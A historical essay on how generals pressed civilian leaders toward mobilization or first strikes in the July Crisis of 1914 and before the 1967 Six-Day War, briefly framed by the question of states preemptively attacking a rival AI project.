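# Military pressure on civilian leaders to strike first in 1914 and 1967

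## What does it mean for soldiers to press a government to strike first?

In July 1914 senior officers in Vienna, St Petersburg and Berlin urged their rulers to mobilize or fight before it was too late, and by 4 August five of Europe's great powers were at war. In May and June 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert on Israel's border, the Israeli general staff urged Prime Minister Levi Eshkol to attack, and Israel did so on 5 June. Historians and political scientists have long used such crises to debate whether soldiers are more willing than civilians to strike first.

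On 29 July 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke (1914), warned Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg in a memorandum, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, that Germany's military situation was getting worse by the day. On the evening of 28 May 1967 the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, went to army headquarters to tell his generals that the government had decided to wait, and they argued with him for more than an hour, according to the historian Michael Oren (2003), in *Levi Eshkol, Forgotten Hero*. Germany was at war three days after the memorandum and Israel eight days after the meeting. This timing doesn't prove that pressure from the soldiers caused the wars, because the other side was acting too and some of the civilians had their own reasons for wanting war.

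The question has come back because advisers may soon urge a government to attack a rival AI project before it succeeds. A rival AI project here means another state's effort to build AI that matches or far exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of those advisers would come from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so it matters whether such people tend to favor attacking.

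### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it strikes first because it believes the enemy is about to attack. Eshkol put the preemptive case to his ministers on 21 May 1967. Oren quotes him as saying that the first five minutes of a war would be decisive and asking who would hit the other's airfields first. A state attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects to fight a later war on worse terms. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981 was preventive because Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and the Israeli government feared what would happen once it had one.

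Preemptive and preventive attacks rest on different kinds of evidence. A government that preempts needs to know what its enemy intends in the next hours or days, and a mistake about that can soon become obvious. A government that attacks preventively relies on a forecast of the balance of power some years ahead, and in those years it could also arm, find allies or negotiate. International lawyers have accordingly been more tolerant of preemption. They usually cite an 1841 letter in which the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, allowed a first blow in self-defense only where the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

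The June 1967 war is the usual textbook example of preemption, though not everyone accepts it as one. In *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, Kurtulus (2007) sets three conditions for preemption: an acute crisis with forces on high alert, vulnerable offensive weapons, and rough parity in the two sides' offensive capabilities. Presumably, a side has little reason to expect an attack without a crisis, and little to gain from hitting weapons first if they are not vulnerable. A much stronger side can also absorb the opening blow, so it has less need to strike first. Kurtulus argues that the circumstances of 1967 did not meet all three conditions.

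The terms are also used loosely for 1914. The editorial summary in the English edition of Moltke's memorandum calls the mobilization he wanted "preemptive", while the German edition, *Intervention der Armee anlässlich der Julikrise*, uses the word *präventiv*. Neither term fits exactly. Moltke claimed that Russian and French preparations, if unchecked, would let both countries mobilize faster than Germany could, not that Russia was about to attack. This is the logic of prevention (fight now, because later will be worse) applied to a matter of days. Officers in the middle of a crisis often argue like this, which is one reason a general's request for action can be hard to classify even when its text survives.

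### Mobilization, and why in Germany it meant invasion

Mobilization means calling up reservists and moving an army to its war positions. It can be partial, covering some districts or units, or general, covering the whole army. In its partial mobilization of July 1914, Austria-Hungary readied eight army corps against Serbia, by Moltke's count. Five days later, the Tsar ordered a general mobilization of the Russian army.

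Most armies could mobilize and then wait without attacking. On 31 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II assured the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, that Russian troops would take no provocative action while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. In 1967, Israel kept reservists under arms for more than two weeks and attacked only after a separate government decision. The wait cost the economy so much that Israel sent some of them home, according to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archives' *The "Waiting Period"*.

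German mobilization worked differently because of the plan behind it. The general staff expected to fight France and Russia together. Russia was huge and had fewer railways for its size, so German planners expected it to need about six weeks to bring its full strength into the war. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until 1906, and Moltke after him planned to beat France in that time. Seven of Germany's eight field armies would go west, and trains would then carry the victorious troops east. The French had fortified their border with Germany, so the main force had to go around it through neutral Belgium and Luxembourg. The railways it needed ran through the Belgian fortress city of Liège. Moltke's version of the plan therefore had German brigades seize Liège in the first days of mobilization, before the Belgians could prepare its defenses and well before the main German armies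 had finished assembling.

The order to mobilize was therefore also an order to cross a neutral border almost at once. In August 1914 German troops entered Luxembourg on the first day of mobilization and Belgium on the third. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its alternative plan for deploying mainly against Russia, so by July 1914 Germany had no prepared way to mobilize against Russia alone. A quarrel in the Balkans would lead Germany to invade Belgium and France whatever France did. German diplomats warned the Russian government that Russian general mobilization would bring German mobilization, and that German mobilization meant war.

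The same plan explains why German officers counted days so anxiously. It could succeed only if Germany moved faster than Russia, and every day of quiet Russian preparation reduced that advantage. The plan also meant that a general in Berlin who asked only for mobilization was asking for war, while a general in St Petersburg who made the same request might want readiness or leverage, though if he understood the German plan he also knew that war was likely to follow.

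### The two crises in outline

The German government treated the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia as having in effect begun with the breach of 25 July. Vancouver Island University's *The July Crisis* includes the government's statement of this view. The dates below are those of the formal acts.

| 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. |
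| 5–6 July | Wilhelm II and Bethmann Hollweg promise Austria-Hungary German support. |
| 7 July | Ministers in Vienna discuss war with Serbia. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objects; he gives way a week later. |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary hands Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit. |
| 24–25 July | The Russian ministers and then the Tsar agree in principle to a partial mobilization. |
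| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the terms. Austria-Hungary breaks off relations and orders partial mobilization. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Moltke sends his memorandum. The Tsar approves general mobilization, then cancels it that evening and allows only a partial one. |
| 30 July | The Tsar orders general mobilization, to begin the next day. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. Germany demands that Russia stop its own. |
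| 1 August | Germany orders general mobilization and declares war on Russia. France orders general mobilization. |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg. Germany demands passage through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

Israelis call the three weeks between Egypt's move into Sinai and their own attack the waiting period.

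| 1967 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 May | Egypt begins moving troops into Sinai. Eshkol puts Israel's regular army on alert. |
| 16 May | Egypt tells the United Nations peacekeepers in Sinai to leave. Israel calls up 18,000 reservists. |
| 17 May | Egyptian aircraft fly over Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. |
| 22–23 May | President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt closes the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port of Eilat. Israeli ministers agree to an American request for 48 hours of diplomacy. |
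| 26 May | Ministers meet with the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, and postpone a decision. |
| 27–28 May | The cabinet argues almost until dawn, meets again that afternoon and decides to wait. Eshkol faces the general staff in the evening. |
| 30 May | Jordan signs a defense pact with Egypt. |
| 1 June | Eshkol gives up the defense ministry to Moshe Dayan, a former chief of staff, in a broader coalition. |
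| 2 June | Ministers meet the general staff at army headquarters. |
| 4 June | The government votes for war. |
| 5 June | Israeli aircraft destroy much of Egypt's air force on the ground. |

Accounts differ on when ministers and generals held their joint meeting. Oren and The Times of Israel's *A military and diplomatic noose is being cinched around us* put it on 3 June. The historian Ami Gluska puts it on Friday 2 June at 09:25, and the journalist Ronny Sofer writes in *Eshkol's steel nerves* that Eshkol sent everyone home afterward for the Sabbath, which fits a Friday. The earlier date is better supported. According to Rabinovich, the date for war was also settled on 2 June, when Dayan met Eshkol and Rabin, which would make the government's vote on 4 June closer to a ratification than a decision.

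### Who advises and who decides

A general staff is the body of senior officers that plans for war and advises the government on it. In Berlin, its chief had direct access to the Kaiser and did not answer to the chancellor. In Israel, it consisted of the senior generals under Rabin, who answered to Eshkol as defense minister and through him to the cabinet. Civilian authority means the ministers, or in 1914 the monarch, with the legal right to decide on war. The word "civilian" does not quite fit emperors who wore uniform and held supreme command of their armies, but it is used here to distinguish those who could authorize war from those who advised them.

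In Russia that was one man, the Tsar. The Fundamental Laws of April 1906 gave an elected parliament, the Duma, a share in making laws, but Northern Virginia Community College's *Fundamental Laws, 1906* shows that Article 4 still vested "supreme autocratic power" in the Tsar. According to the Presidential Library's *'Fundamental laws of the Russian Empire' approved*, he ran foreign policy, appointed and dismissed ministers, and headed the army and navy, and war was declared in his name.

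Germany's Kaiser had slightly less legal freedom to declare war. Article 11 of the 1871 constitution, which German History in Documents and Images publishes in translation, let him declare war in the name of the empire. But he needed the consent of the Federal Council, a chamber of delegates from the German states, unless an enemy had attacked German territory. The council consented without difficulty on 1 August 1914. The elected Reichstag voted on money for the war but had no vote on the war itself.

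In Austria-Hungary, Emperor Franz Joseph commanded the armed forces and had the power to declare war under an Austrian constitutional law of 1867. A council made up of the ministers Austria and Hungary shared and the two prime ministers advised him. The Hungarian prime minister, Tisza, also had a recognized say in foreign policy, which let him delay the decision for a week in July.

Israel in 1967 had no such single figure. Yaacov Lozowick, who published extracts from the cabinet's secret transcripts in Tablet, points out that the country has no commander-in-chief. The army answers to the cabinet, where every minister, including the prime minister, has one vote. Oren's account does not quite fit this description, since he writes that Eshkol could have cast an extra vote to break the nine-to-nine tie of 28 May and chose not to. Much of this arrangement was custom. The army's legal basis was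 a 1948 ordinance until parliament replaced it with a fuller law in 1976, as the Center for Israel Education's *March 31, 1976* records. A later constitutional provision, quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Will an Amendment to Israel's National Security Law Change the Rules*, lets the state begin a war only by government decision. *The Israeli Decision to Go to War in June 1967* (2017), though critical of the official Israeli story, agrees that the government alone had that legal power in 1967 too.

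The Israeli government worded its decision of 4 June 1967 in deliberately bland terms. The public text, as given in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Six-Day War*, only authorized the prime minister and the defense minister to take "steps necessary for the protection of Israel." In Oren's account, ministers actually resolved to launch a military strike and left the timing to others.

Under these rules, a Russian general had to persuade the Tsar, and could hope to do so in a single audience. Israeli generals had to persuade a divided cabinet of eighteen, several of whom saw it as their job to restrain the army.

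### Advice, pressure, withholding and disobedience

Accounts of both crises tend not to distinguish between four kinds of conduct that need different evidence. One is giving advice, which means telling the government what force can achieve and what losses it would bring, recommending a course, and accepting the government's decision. When Egyptian troops entered Sinai, Rabin recommended calling up all the reserves. Eshkol refused and put only the regular army on alert, and Rabin went along with that decision.

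An officer presses a case when he keeps arguing after the government has answered, recruits allies, or argues about matters outside his expertise. Moltke, for example, titled his memorandum an appraisal of the political situation, and most of it concerns alliances and who would be blamed for a war. Only the end deals with military timing. Pressing is lawful, and no sharp line separates it from advice. A chief of staff who thinks delay will get his soldiers killed should say so, probably more than once.

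Withholding an option is harder to detect, because an option that nobody prepares leaves little trace in the minutes. In 1914 the German general staff did not have to argue against mobilizing only in the east, because it had no current plan for doing so. Withholding can also work against war. In 2010, according to an Israeli television report that the Israel Democracy Institute summarizes with some caution, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his defense minister told the army to prepare to attack Iran's nuclear sites by a set date. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, replied that the army could not carry out a successful attack, and the discussion ended there. Ministers without military expertise would have struggled to tell whether this was honest advice or whether he was understating what the army could do and so taking the decision away from them. Civilians also withhold information.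 The institute notes that Israel's state comptrollers found prime ministers and defense ministers making military decisions without telling the security cabinet everything relevant.

Disobedience means acting without an order or against one. Oren finds no evidence that the confrontation of 28 May 1967 was an attempted putsch, as some Israeli historians have described it, and The Times of Israel concludes that the record of the later joint meeting does not support talk of a coup. *The Israeli Decision to Go to War in June 1967* calls the military command instrumental in the decision for war, but officers can be instrumental by pressing hard while still obeying. In Oren's account, the nearest thing to disobedience came from a civilian, after the war had started. On 8 June the cabinet put off a decision on attacking Syria. Before dawn the next morning, Dayan, the defense minister, telephoned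 the northern commander and ordered the attack himself. Eshkol heard about it indirectly and was furious, but he let the order stand.

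## Why did Conrad von Hötzendorf campaign for war against Serbia for so long?

Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf pressed for war longer than any other officer in either crisis. He became chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff in November 1906 and spent much of the next eight years asking for war against Serbia or Italy. Sass recalls in *Conrad Urges War Against Serbia* that when Conrad died in 1925, the Austrian socialist leader Otto Bauer counted him among the five or six men in Europe most responsible for the First World War. Yet Conrad's superiors refused him every time until July 1914, and by then the foreign minister wanted to declare war sooner than Conrad did.

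### Eight years of proposals

According to Kronenbitter (2016), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)*, the chief of the general staff had great influence, but the limits of his authority were unclear. He formally assisted the war minister but in practice reported directly to Emperor Franz Joseph, and his staff had a monopoly on war planning. The Emperor and the foreign minister were responsible for foreign policy, but Conrad kept intruding on it.

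Conrad had argued for preventive war against Italy or Serbia before he became chief of the general staff. The heir to the throne, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, secured his appointment, partly because he liked Conrad's plans to modernize the army and partly, in Kronenbitter's account, because Conrad wanted firm action against Italian nationalists who claimed Austrian territory. Conrad planned to attack Italy even though it was formally an ally of Austria-Hungary.

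In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, a province it had occupied for thirty years and where many Serbs lived. Serbia protested, and Conrad wanted to attack. The foreign minister, Alois Lexa von Aehrenthal, preferred to make Serbia back down, and in March 1909 it did. In the autumn of 1911 Italy sent an army to conquer Libya, and Conrad urged an attack on Italy while those troops were overseas. Aehrenthal objected to the idea and to a general running his own foreign policy. By Conrad's account, Franz Joseph told him that the policy he was criticizing was the Emperor's own, and that it was a policy of peace. The Emperor dismissed him at the end of the year.

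Conrad was out of office for only a year. Aehrenthal died in February 1912, and that autumn Serbia and its allies went to war with the Ottoman Empire and quickly won. With a larger war in prospect, Franz Ferdinand insisted on having Conrad back, and the Emperor agreed in December 1912, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Conrad von Hötzendorf, Franz Xaver Josef Graf* (2014). Franz Joseph had removed Conrad for overstepping his office but took him back when he thought he might need a commander, so he evidently did not consider Conrad's support for preventive war disqualifying.

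Histories often repeat that Conrad called for war 25 times in 1913. *The First World War: To Arms* (2001), by the historian Hew Strachan, is the source of the figure, which covers his proposals for war against Serbia between 1 January 1913 and 1 January 1914. Strachan does not list the occasions in the sentence that gives the total, and the total depends on whether one counts only formal submissions to the Emperor or also letters and conversations. Conrad's calls for war are easier to count than those of generals who published less, because he recorded his advice in five volumes of memoirs. The figure is best taken to mean that he raised the subject about every two weeks, not that he drew up 25 separate plans.

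### The case as he made it

Conrad believed that states, like species, lived by struggle, and that a state which only defended itself was already losing. He applied this belief to Austria-Hungary, an empire of about fifty million people in which Germans and Hungarians ruled over many Slavs. Serbia had roughly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 and was attracting the loyalty of Serbs and other South Slavs within the empire. Conrad thought the South Slavs would inevitably unite, either inside the monarchy, which would end Serbian independence, or under Serbia, in which case the monarchy would lose its southern provinces and perhaps cease to exist.

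Conrad wrote in his memoirs that Austria-Hungary's relationship with Serbia, and with Serbia's backer, Russia, was the root of all the monarchy's troubles. He said he would have preferred to bring Serbia into a permanent federal union peacefully and to use force only if it refused. No Serbian government was likely to give up its independence on request, so in practice the peaceful option would also have led to war.

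The rest of his argument was about timing. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and was rebuilding its army. Vienna no longer trusted its allies Italy and Romania. Conrad reasoned that if war with some of these states was certain, Austria-Hungary should fight them soon and one at a time. This was preventive reasoning. 1914-1918-Online calls the strategy he favored after the assassination "preemptive", but Conrad did not claim that Serbia was about to invade.

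Even if Conrad's forecast was right, it's hard to see how victory would have solved the problem. Annexing Serbia would have added several million resentful Slavs to an empire that was struggling to govern the ones it had, and Hungary's leaders firmly opposed taking in more. A beaten but independent Serbia would have had a stronger reason for revenge. Conrad also treated the monarchy's decline as inevitable, although Franz Ferdinand had plans to reorganize the state and reduce Hungary's power. Those plans might well have failed, but they were an alternative that a preventive war would have cut short.

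The historians Mark Grotelueschen and Derek Varble suggest that Conrad also had a private motive. He was in love with a married woman, Gina von Reininghaus, and may have hoped that winning a war would make it easier to get the Church to end her marriage. This cannot explain much, since he was calling for preventive war before the affair began in 1907.

### What he knew about his own army

Conrad knew that Austria-Hungary's odds were already poor, which weakened his case for fighting before they got worse. By Kronenbitter's figures, he could count on 48.5 infantry divisions in 1914. Eight would guard the Balkan frontier, and at least 28 would face Russia or Italy. The rest, a force of four corps called B-Group, could go to either Serbia or Russia. The army was short of modern field artillery and had too few reserve formations. Austro-Hungarian planners feared being outnumbered two to one if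 Russia entered the war.

The Austro-Hungarian general staff had once expected to make up for smaller numbers by deploying faster. Kronenbitter dates the loss of that advantage to about 1912, by which time Russia had rebuilt its forces and was improving its railways. The general staff could not follow Russian preparations closely, because one of its officers, Colonel Alfred Redl, had sold secrets to the Russians and wrecked its spy network in Russia. Conrad argued that willpower and a determined offensive could still beat a larger army. Most European staffs believed something similar, although their observers in South Africa and Manchuria had sent back ample reports of what modern firepower did to attacking troops.

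Conrad's own words in 1914 suggest he did not fully believe the preventive argument. He told colleagues that war in 1909 would have been a card game with a winning hand on the table, and in 1912–13 a game with fair chances, but that it now meant staking everything on one throw. On the day of the assassination he wrote to Reininghaus that the struggle would be hopeless but had to be fought, because so old a monarchy and so glorious an army could not perish without glory. By then he was still asking for the war he had always wanted, but he had given up the preventive argument for it, which requires a decent chance of winning the earlier war.

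### Who held him back

Franz Joseph, who was 83 in the summer of 1914, had lost wars in 1859 and 1866 and was wary of another. But in October 1913, when Serbian troops refused to leave Albania, he was willing to use force if Austria-Hungary had solid legal grounds, according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014).

Franz Ferdinand did more to stop Conrad, even though he had twice got him the post. He wanted an understanding with Russia and believed that a war with Serbia would bring Russia in. He pleaded for a limited war against Serbia in late 1912, but Rauchensteiner regards this as an isolated exception. Sass's *Franz Ferdinand Opposes War with Serbia* describes a 1913 letter in which the Archduke warned the new foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, against Conrad's influence.

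Germany also restrained Vienna in December 1912. After Britain warned that Russia would fight for Serbia, the Kaiser and his senior officers decided to withdraw the support they had promised Austria-Hungary and to put off any general war, according to *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014). They did so because German armaments were not yet ready.

Berchtold, who succeeded Aehrenthal in February 1912, also restrained Conrad at first. According to Sass, Conrad had largely won him over by September 1913 after months of argument, though the two still wanted different things. During the October crisis, Berchtold suggested occupying the Serbian town of Šabac until Serbia gave way. Conrad rejected this half measure, replying, "either we want war or we don't". Berchtold sent an ultimatum instead, and Serbia withdrew its troops from Albania. Berchtold concluded that a threat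 with a deadline worked, while Conrad saw only that Serbia had escaped again by giving in. In July 1914 the ministers made sure that Serbia could not escape this way a third time.

### What the assassination removed

By the autumn of 1913 Conrad and Archduke Franz Ferdinand had fallen out badly. The Archduke criticized Conrad so harshly at the army maneuvers that Conrad offered to resign. According to Rauchensteiner, Franz Ferdinand refused because he thought it would look bad to change the chief of the general staff three times in two years. Rauchensteiner's chapter *Bloody Sundays* lists, among the purposes of the Archduke's journey to Bosnia in June 1914, watching General Oskar Potiorek, the likeliest successor, handle troops in the field. Potiorek did well, and Conrad was due to lose his post about six months later.

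The murder of Franz Ferdinand on 28 June removed the man at court most opposed to a war with Serbia and kept Conrad, its chief advocate, in office. Potiorek, who had been responsible for security in Sarajevo, was soon urging action against Serbia too. The killing also gave Franz Joseph the kind of grievance he had wanted in 1913, since the assassins had got their weapons from members of a secret Serbian society linked to the head of Serbian military intelligence.

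Conrad reportedly reacted by calling the murder Serbia's declaration of war and saying it "can only be answered by war." According to Rauchensteiner's notes, these words come from Conrad's memoirs, so they may be more polished than what he said at the time. Their substance is not in doubt, because Conrad went to Berchtold the next day and pressed for mobilization, and Berchtold later summed up the advice as "war, war, war".

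### Tisza and the harvest

Berchtold wanted to wait for the police investigation and for an answer from Germany. Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, opposed the war itself and told the Emperor so in writing on 1 July. After Germany promised its support on 5 and 6 July, Tisza was the only one still opposed.

On 7 July, Berchtold chaired a meeting of ministers from both halves of the empire and asked whether the time had come to make Serbia harmless for good by force. The Austrian prime minister, Karl von Stürgkh, and the finance minister, Leon von Biliński, both civilians, favored war. So did the war minister, General Alexander von Krobatin, who argued that another diplomatic success would be worthless. Tisza rejected a surprise attack. He wanted to give Serbia demands that were hard but possible to meet, and he warned that Russia would fight to prevent Serbia's destruction. The others agreed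 to make demands first, so long as they were severe enough to make refusal nearly certain. Conrad joined the discussion to answer military questions, chiefly whether the army could mobilize against Serbia first and turn against Russia later. He said it could, if he knew early enough what Russia would do. The civilian majority already favored war, so Conrad did not need to persuade the meeting to fight.

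Tisza wrote to the Emperor again on 8 July and gave way on the 14th. He was swayed partly by German insistence, since refusing might lose Austria-Hungary its only reliable ally. His confidant István Burián also urged him to agree, and he became less afraid that Romania would use a war to seize Transylvania, the Hungarian province with a Romanian majority. In return for his consent, the ministers agreed on 19 July that Austria-Hungary would annex no Serbian territory beyond small corrections of the border. For Conrad, who had wanted to absorb Serbia into the monarchy, this promise removed much of the reason for fighting, but he did not expect it to be kept after a victory.

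*Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf*, a short biography, correctly describes him as pushing for immediate military action after the murders, but his own leave arrangements had made this impractical. He had let large numbers of soldiers go home to bring in the harvest, and many were not due back until 25 July. Recalling them early would have damaged the food supply, upset the railway schedules and alerted the rest of Europe to Austria-Hungary's plans. Berchtold even asked Conrad and Krobatin to go on holiday so that nothing would seem to be happening. Rauchensteiner judges that other governments would at first have understood an immediate move against Serbia, but that this sympathy soon faded.

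### The quarrel over the date

Serbia's conciliatory reply of 25 July worried Foreign Minister Berchtold because it gave the other powers a basis for negotiation. According to Conrad's memoirs, Berchtold told him on 26 July that he wanted to declare war as soon as possible to end outside interference. Conrad wanted to wait until the army could begin operations, which he expected to be around 12 August. Berchtold replied that the diplomatic situation would not hold that long.

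Conrad published this exchange after the war, when he was presenting himself as a military expert with no voice in the great decisions, and it suited that purpose. But his account is consistent with two other facts. The army did invade Serbia on 12 August, and Berchtold gave the Emperor the same reason for haste. According to Rauchensteiner, Berchtold asked Franz Joseph on 26 July to sign the declaration of war, explaining that the Serbian answer might still lead to an attempt at mediation, which a declaration would forestall. Franz Joseph accepted this, and the declaration went out on 28 July, about two weeks before the army could act on it.

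Conrad wanted the same war as Berchtold and asked for a delay only so that the army could fight it properly. But the delay would also have given Britain and the other powers two more weeks to find a settlement, and Berchtold rejected it for exactly that reason.

The early declaration brought no military advantage. The partial mobilization committed half the army's corps to Serbia, and B-Group's trains headed south. Kronenbitter considers this too many corps if Russia was likely to intervene. Conrad kept B-Group on the Serbian front as long as he could, even as Russia mobilized and Moltke telegraphed from Berlin on 30 July urging him to turn against Russia. When Vienna ordered general mobilization on 31 July, the railways had to carry the main army to the Russian frontier before they could bring B-Group back. B-Group had too little time in Serbia to make a difference there, and the Serbian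 army drove out the first invasion by 24 August. B-Group also reached the Russian front too late for the opening battles.

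## Did Russia's generals push the Tsar into general mobilization?

Conrad planned to attack Serbia first, but this depended on what Russia would do. The Russian government decided only on the afternoon of 30 July, when Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilization for the second time in two days. His generals had asked him for it by telephone that morning, and he had refused. A few hours later he agreed when the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, came to see him in person. Sazonov took his main argument and his deadline from the generals, but he and his civilian colleagues had accepted the risk of war six days earlier.

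### The ministers choose firmness

Sazonov learned of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia on the morning of 24 July. Before the council of ministers met that afternoon, he talked to the chief of the general staff, General Nikolai Yanushkevich, about mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. Sazonov hoped a partial mobilization would put pressure on Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. Yanushkevich had held his post for less than five months and had spent most of his career in military administration. He raised no objection and sent for the papers.

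At the council, Sazonov argued that Germany had taken Russia's earlier concessions for weakness. According to the memoirs of the finance minister, Peter Bark, the speech that most impressed the ministers came from Alexander Krivoshein, the minister of agriculture and the government's most influential member. Krivoshein admitted that Russia had not finished rearming and doubted that it could ever equal Germany and Austria-Hungary in modern equipment. But he said that concessions had not made those two powers more reasonable, and that the public and the Duma would not forgive a government that failed to stand firm now. He thought a firm stand offered the best chance of avoiding war, though it might fail. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis and colleagues, the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg writes that the aim was to show Germany that Russia had "come to the end of the concessions".

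The war minister, General Vladimir Sukhomlinov, also took a hard line in official meetings in July, but Trachtenberg, following the historian Dominic Lieven, writes that he used informal channels to let Sazonov know how weak Russia was. In November 1912 Sukhomlinov had also pressed for military measures against Austria-Hungary, claiming that it would be better for Russia to begin an unavoidable war soon. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, blocked those measures. Kokovtsov lost his post early in 1914, and nobody at the July council argued for caution in his place.

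The ministers still hoped to avoid fighting. Their journal, published by the World War I Document Archive as *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia* (1914), lists five decisions. They agreed to ask the other powers to get Serbia more time, and to advise the Serbs not to resist an invasion they were too weak to stop. They also authorized the war and navy ministers to ask the Tsar to mobilize the fleet and four military districts (Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan) if events required it. The war minister was to start gathering supplies, and Bark was to reduce the money his ministry held in Germany and Austria.

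Nicholas made one change to the text, writing in the word "Baltic" so that the mobilization would cover the Baltic fleet as well as the Black Sea fleet. Austria-Hungary's navy was in the Adriatic, and the Baltic fleet's likely enemy was Germany. The Tsar himself was therefore the first to extend a measure aimed at Austria-Hungary to forces that faced Germany.

On 25 July the Tsar presided over a second council, which approved the partial mobilization in principle and started secret preparations across European Russia. These steps, which included recalling troops to their barracks and readying the frontier fortresses, would let the army mobilize faster when the order came. Trachtenberg reasons that the ministers must have known the steps were risky, because otherwise they could have taken them openly. The historians Christopher Clark and Sean McMeekin, who put more of the blame for the war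 on Russia, give these preparations great weight.

General Sergei Dobrorolski, who ran the general staff's mobilization section, later wrote that the war was already decided after 24 July and that the telegrams between governments were only for show. Trachtenberg thinks this is too extreme, and the events of the following days support his view. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should "build a golden bridge for Austria", and two days later the Tsar canceled an order for general mobilization.

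### Why the general staff rejected a partial mobilization

Dobrorolski objected as soon as Yanushkevich asked him for the papers on 24 July. The general staff had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and Dobrorolski believed that improvising one and then having to mobilize the whole army a few days later would be disastrous. He gave these reasons in an article he published in exile, which the German archivist Frantz summarized in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*.

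Russian Poland, which formed the Warsaw military district, stuck out westward between German East Prussia and the Austrian province of Galicia. Sazonov's scheme left the district out to avoid alarming Germany, but Russia needed it for any war against Austria-Hungary because it bordered Galicia on the north. Without it, Russia would have no mobilized troops on that side of the front.

Frantz adds that many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts were supposed to assemble inside the Warsaw district, so a partial mobilization would have called them up without a planned destination. Most of the reservists meant to fill units in other districts also lived in Moscow and Kazan. If the army had called these men up under an improvised scheme, it could not easily have sent them where the general plan required them. The trains presented the same problem, since railway staff had worked out their timetables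 for a general mobilization.

Dobrorolski soon convinced Yanushkevich, but Yanushkevich could not convince the court or the other ministers. Sazonov, the foreign minister, kept defending partial mobilization until 28 July. The generals' first struggle was therefore to get him to give up a measure that he had proposed and their own chief had accepted.

Historians generally accept that the general staff had no workable plan for partial mobilization in July 1914. Frantz accepts this too, although he worked in Germany's state archive when Germans were contesting the blame for the war and so had good reason to find fault with a Russian general. In 1912 Sukhomlinov had himself wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, which is somewhat inconsistent with the generals' position in 1914. The inconsistency is smaller because his proposal included part of the Warsaw district.

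The argument shows that a partial mobilization followed by a general one would be worse than a general one from the start, but not that general mobilization was justified. The government could still have ordered neither and continued its secret preparations, which were already narrowing Germany's lead in speed. Russia was also in little danger of a heavy German attack in the first weeks, as its general staff knew from the outline of the German plan. Delay would mainly have hurt the French, who were counting on an early Russian advance into East Prussia.

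Frantz himself objects on political grounds that the Russian general staff treated general mobilization as a matter of organization, though it must have known that Germany would respond by going to war. Dobrorolski replied in effect that the war was coming anyway. He admitted that Russia needed peace to finish an army reform begun in 1913, much of which was due for completion by 1915, but he doubted that its enemies would wait that long. Frantz thinks he offered no evidence for this belief. General mobilization was the safer choice for Russia if Dobrorolski was right about its enemies, but otherwise it brought on the war he feared.

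Unlike Conrad and Moltke, the Russian generals had no preventive motive for fighting in 1914, because they expected to be stronger in later years. They wanted the army ready for a war they thought was only days away. Dale Copeland, who disputes much of Trachtenberg's essay in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, likewise holds that Russia mobilized because its leaders believed war was imminent. The reform would also have removed the technical difficulty, since the general staff expected each district to be able to mobilize on its own by the end of 1914.

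### The canceled order of 29 July

Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia on 28 July ended Sazonov's optimism. According to Dobrorolski, Sazonov told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable and that the army should mobilize without further delay. That evening the general staff drafted two orders, one for partial and one for general mobilization. According to Mental Floss's *The Opening Shots of The Great War*, Nicholas signed both the next morning for Sazonov to use if Austria-Hungary did not halt its operations against Serbia.

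Yanushkevich handed the general order to Dobrorolski, with 30 July as the first day of mobilization. Three ministers also had to sign the order before it was valid, and Dobrorolski spent almost the whole day collecting their signatures. That afternoon the German ambassador warned that if Russia went on mobilizing, Germany would have to mobilize too. Sazonov took this to mean that Germany had chosen war. He conferred with Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich that evening, and they agreed that general mobilization could not wait. The Tsar consented by telephone.

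At about 9:30 p.m., Dobrorolski was at the telegraph office, ready to send the order for general mobilization, when Yanushkevich rang and told him to hold it back. Nicholas had changed his mind after a telegram from his cousin the Kaiser warned that Russian military measures would endanger German mediation. The general staff sent the order for partial mobilization instead, at about midnight.

Dobrorolski returned to Yanushkevich's office, openly angry. Yanushkevich passed on a message from the Tsar, which Frantz quotes. In it, Nicholas took full responsibility for the partial mobilization. He said that the army's representatives had done everything in their power to obtain a general one, and that he had decided against it. He knew that the generals might later blame him for overruling them.

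In a more sinister account of that night, Yanushkevich and Sukhomlinov ignored the Tsar and let general mobilization go ahead without his knowledge. Testimony at Sukhomlinov's 1917 treason trial helped spread this account. Dobrorolski denied it outright, but he was hardly neutral, since he would have been part of the deception.

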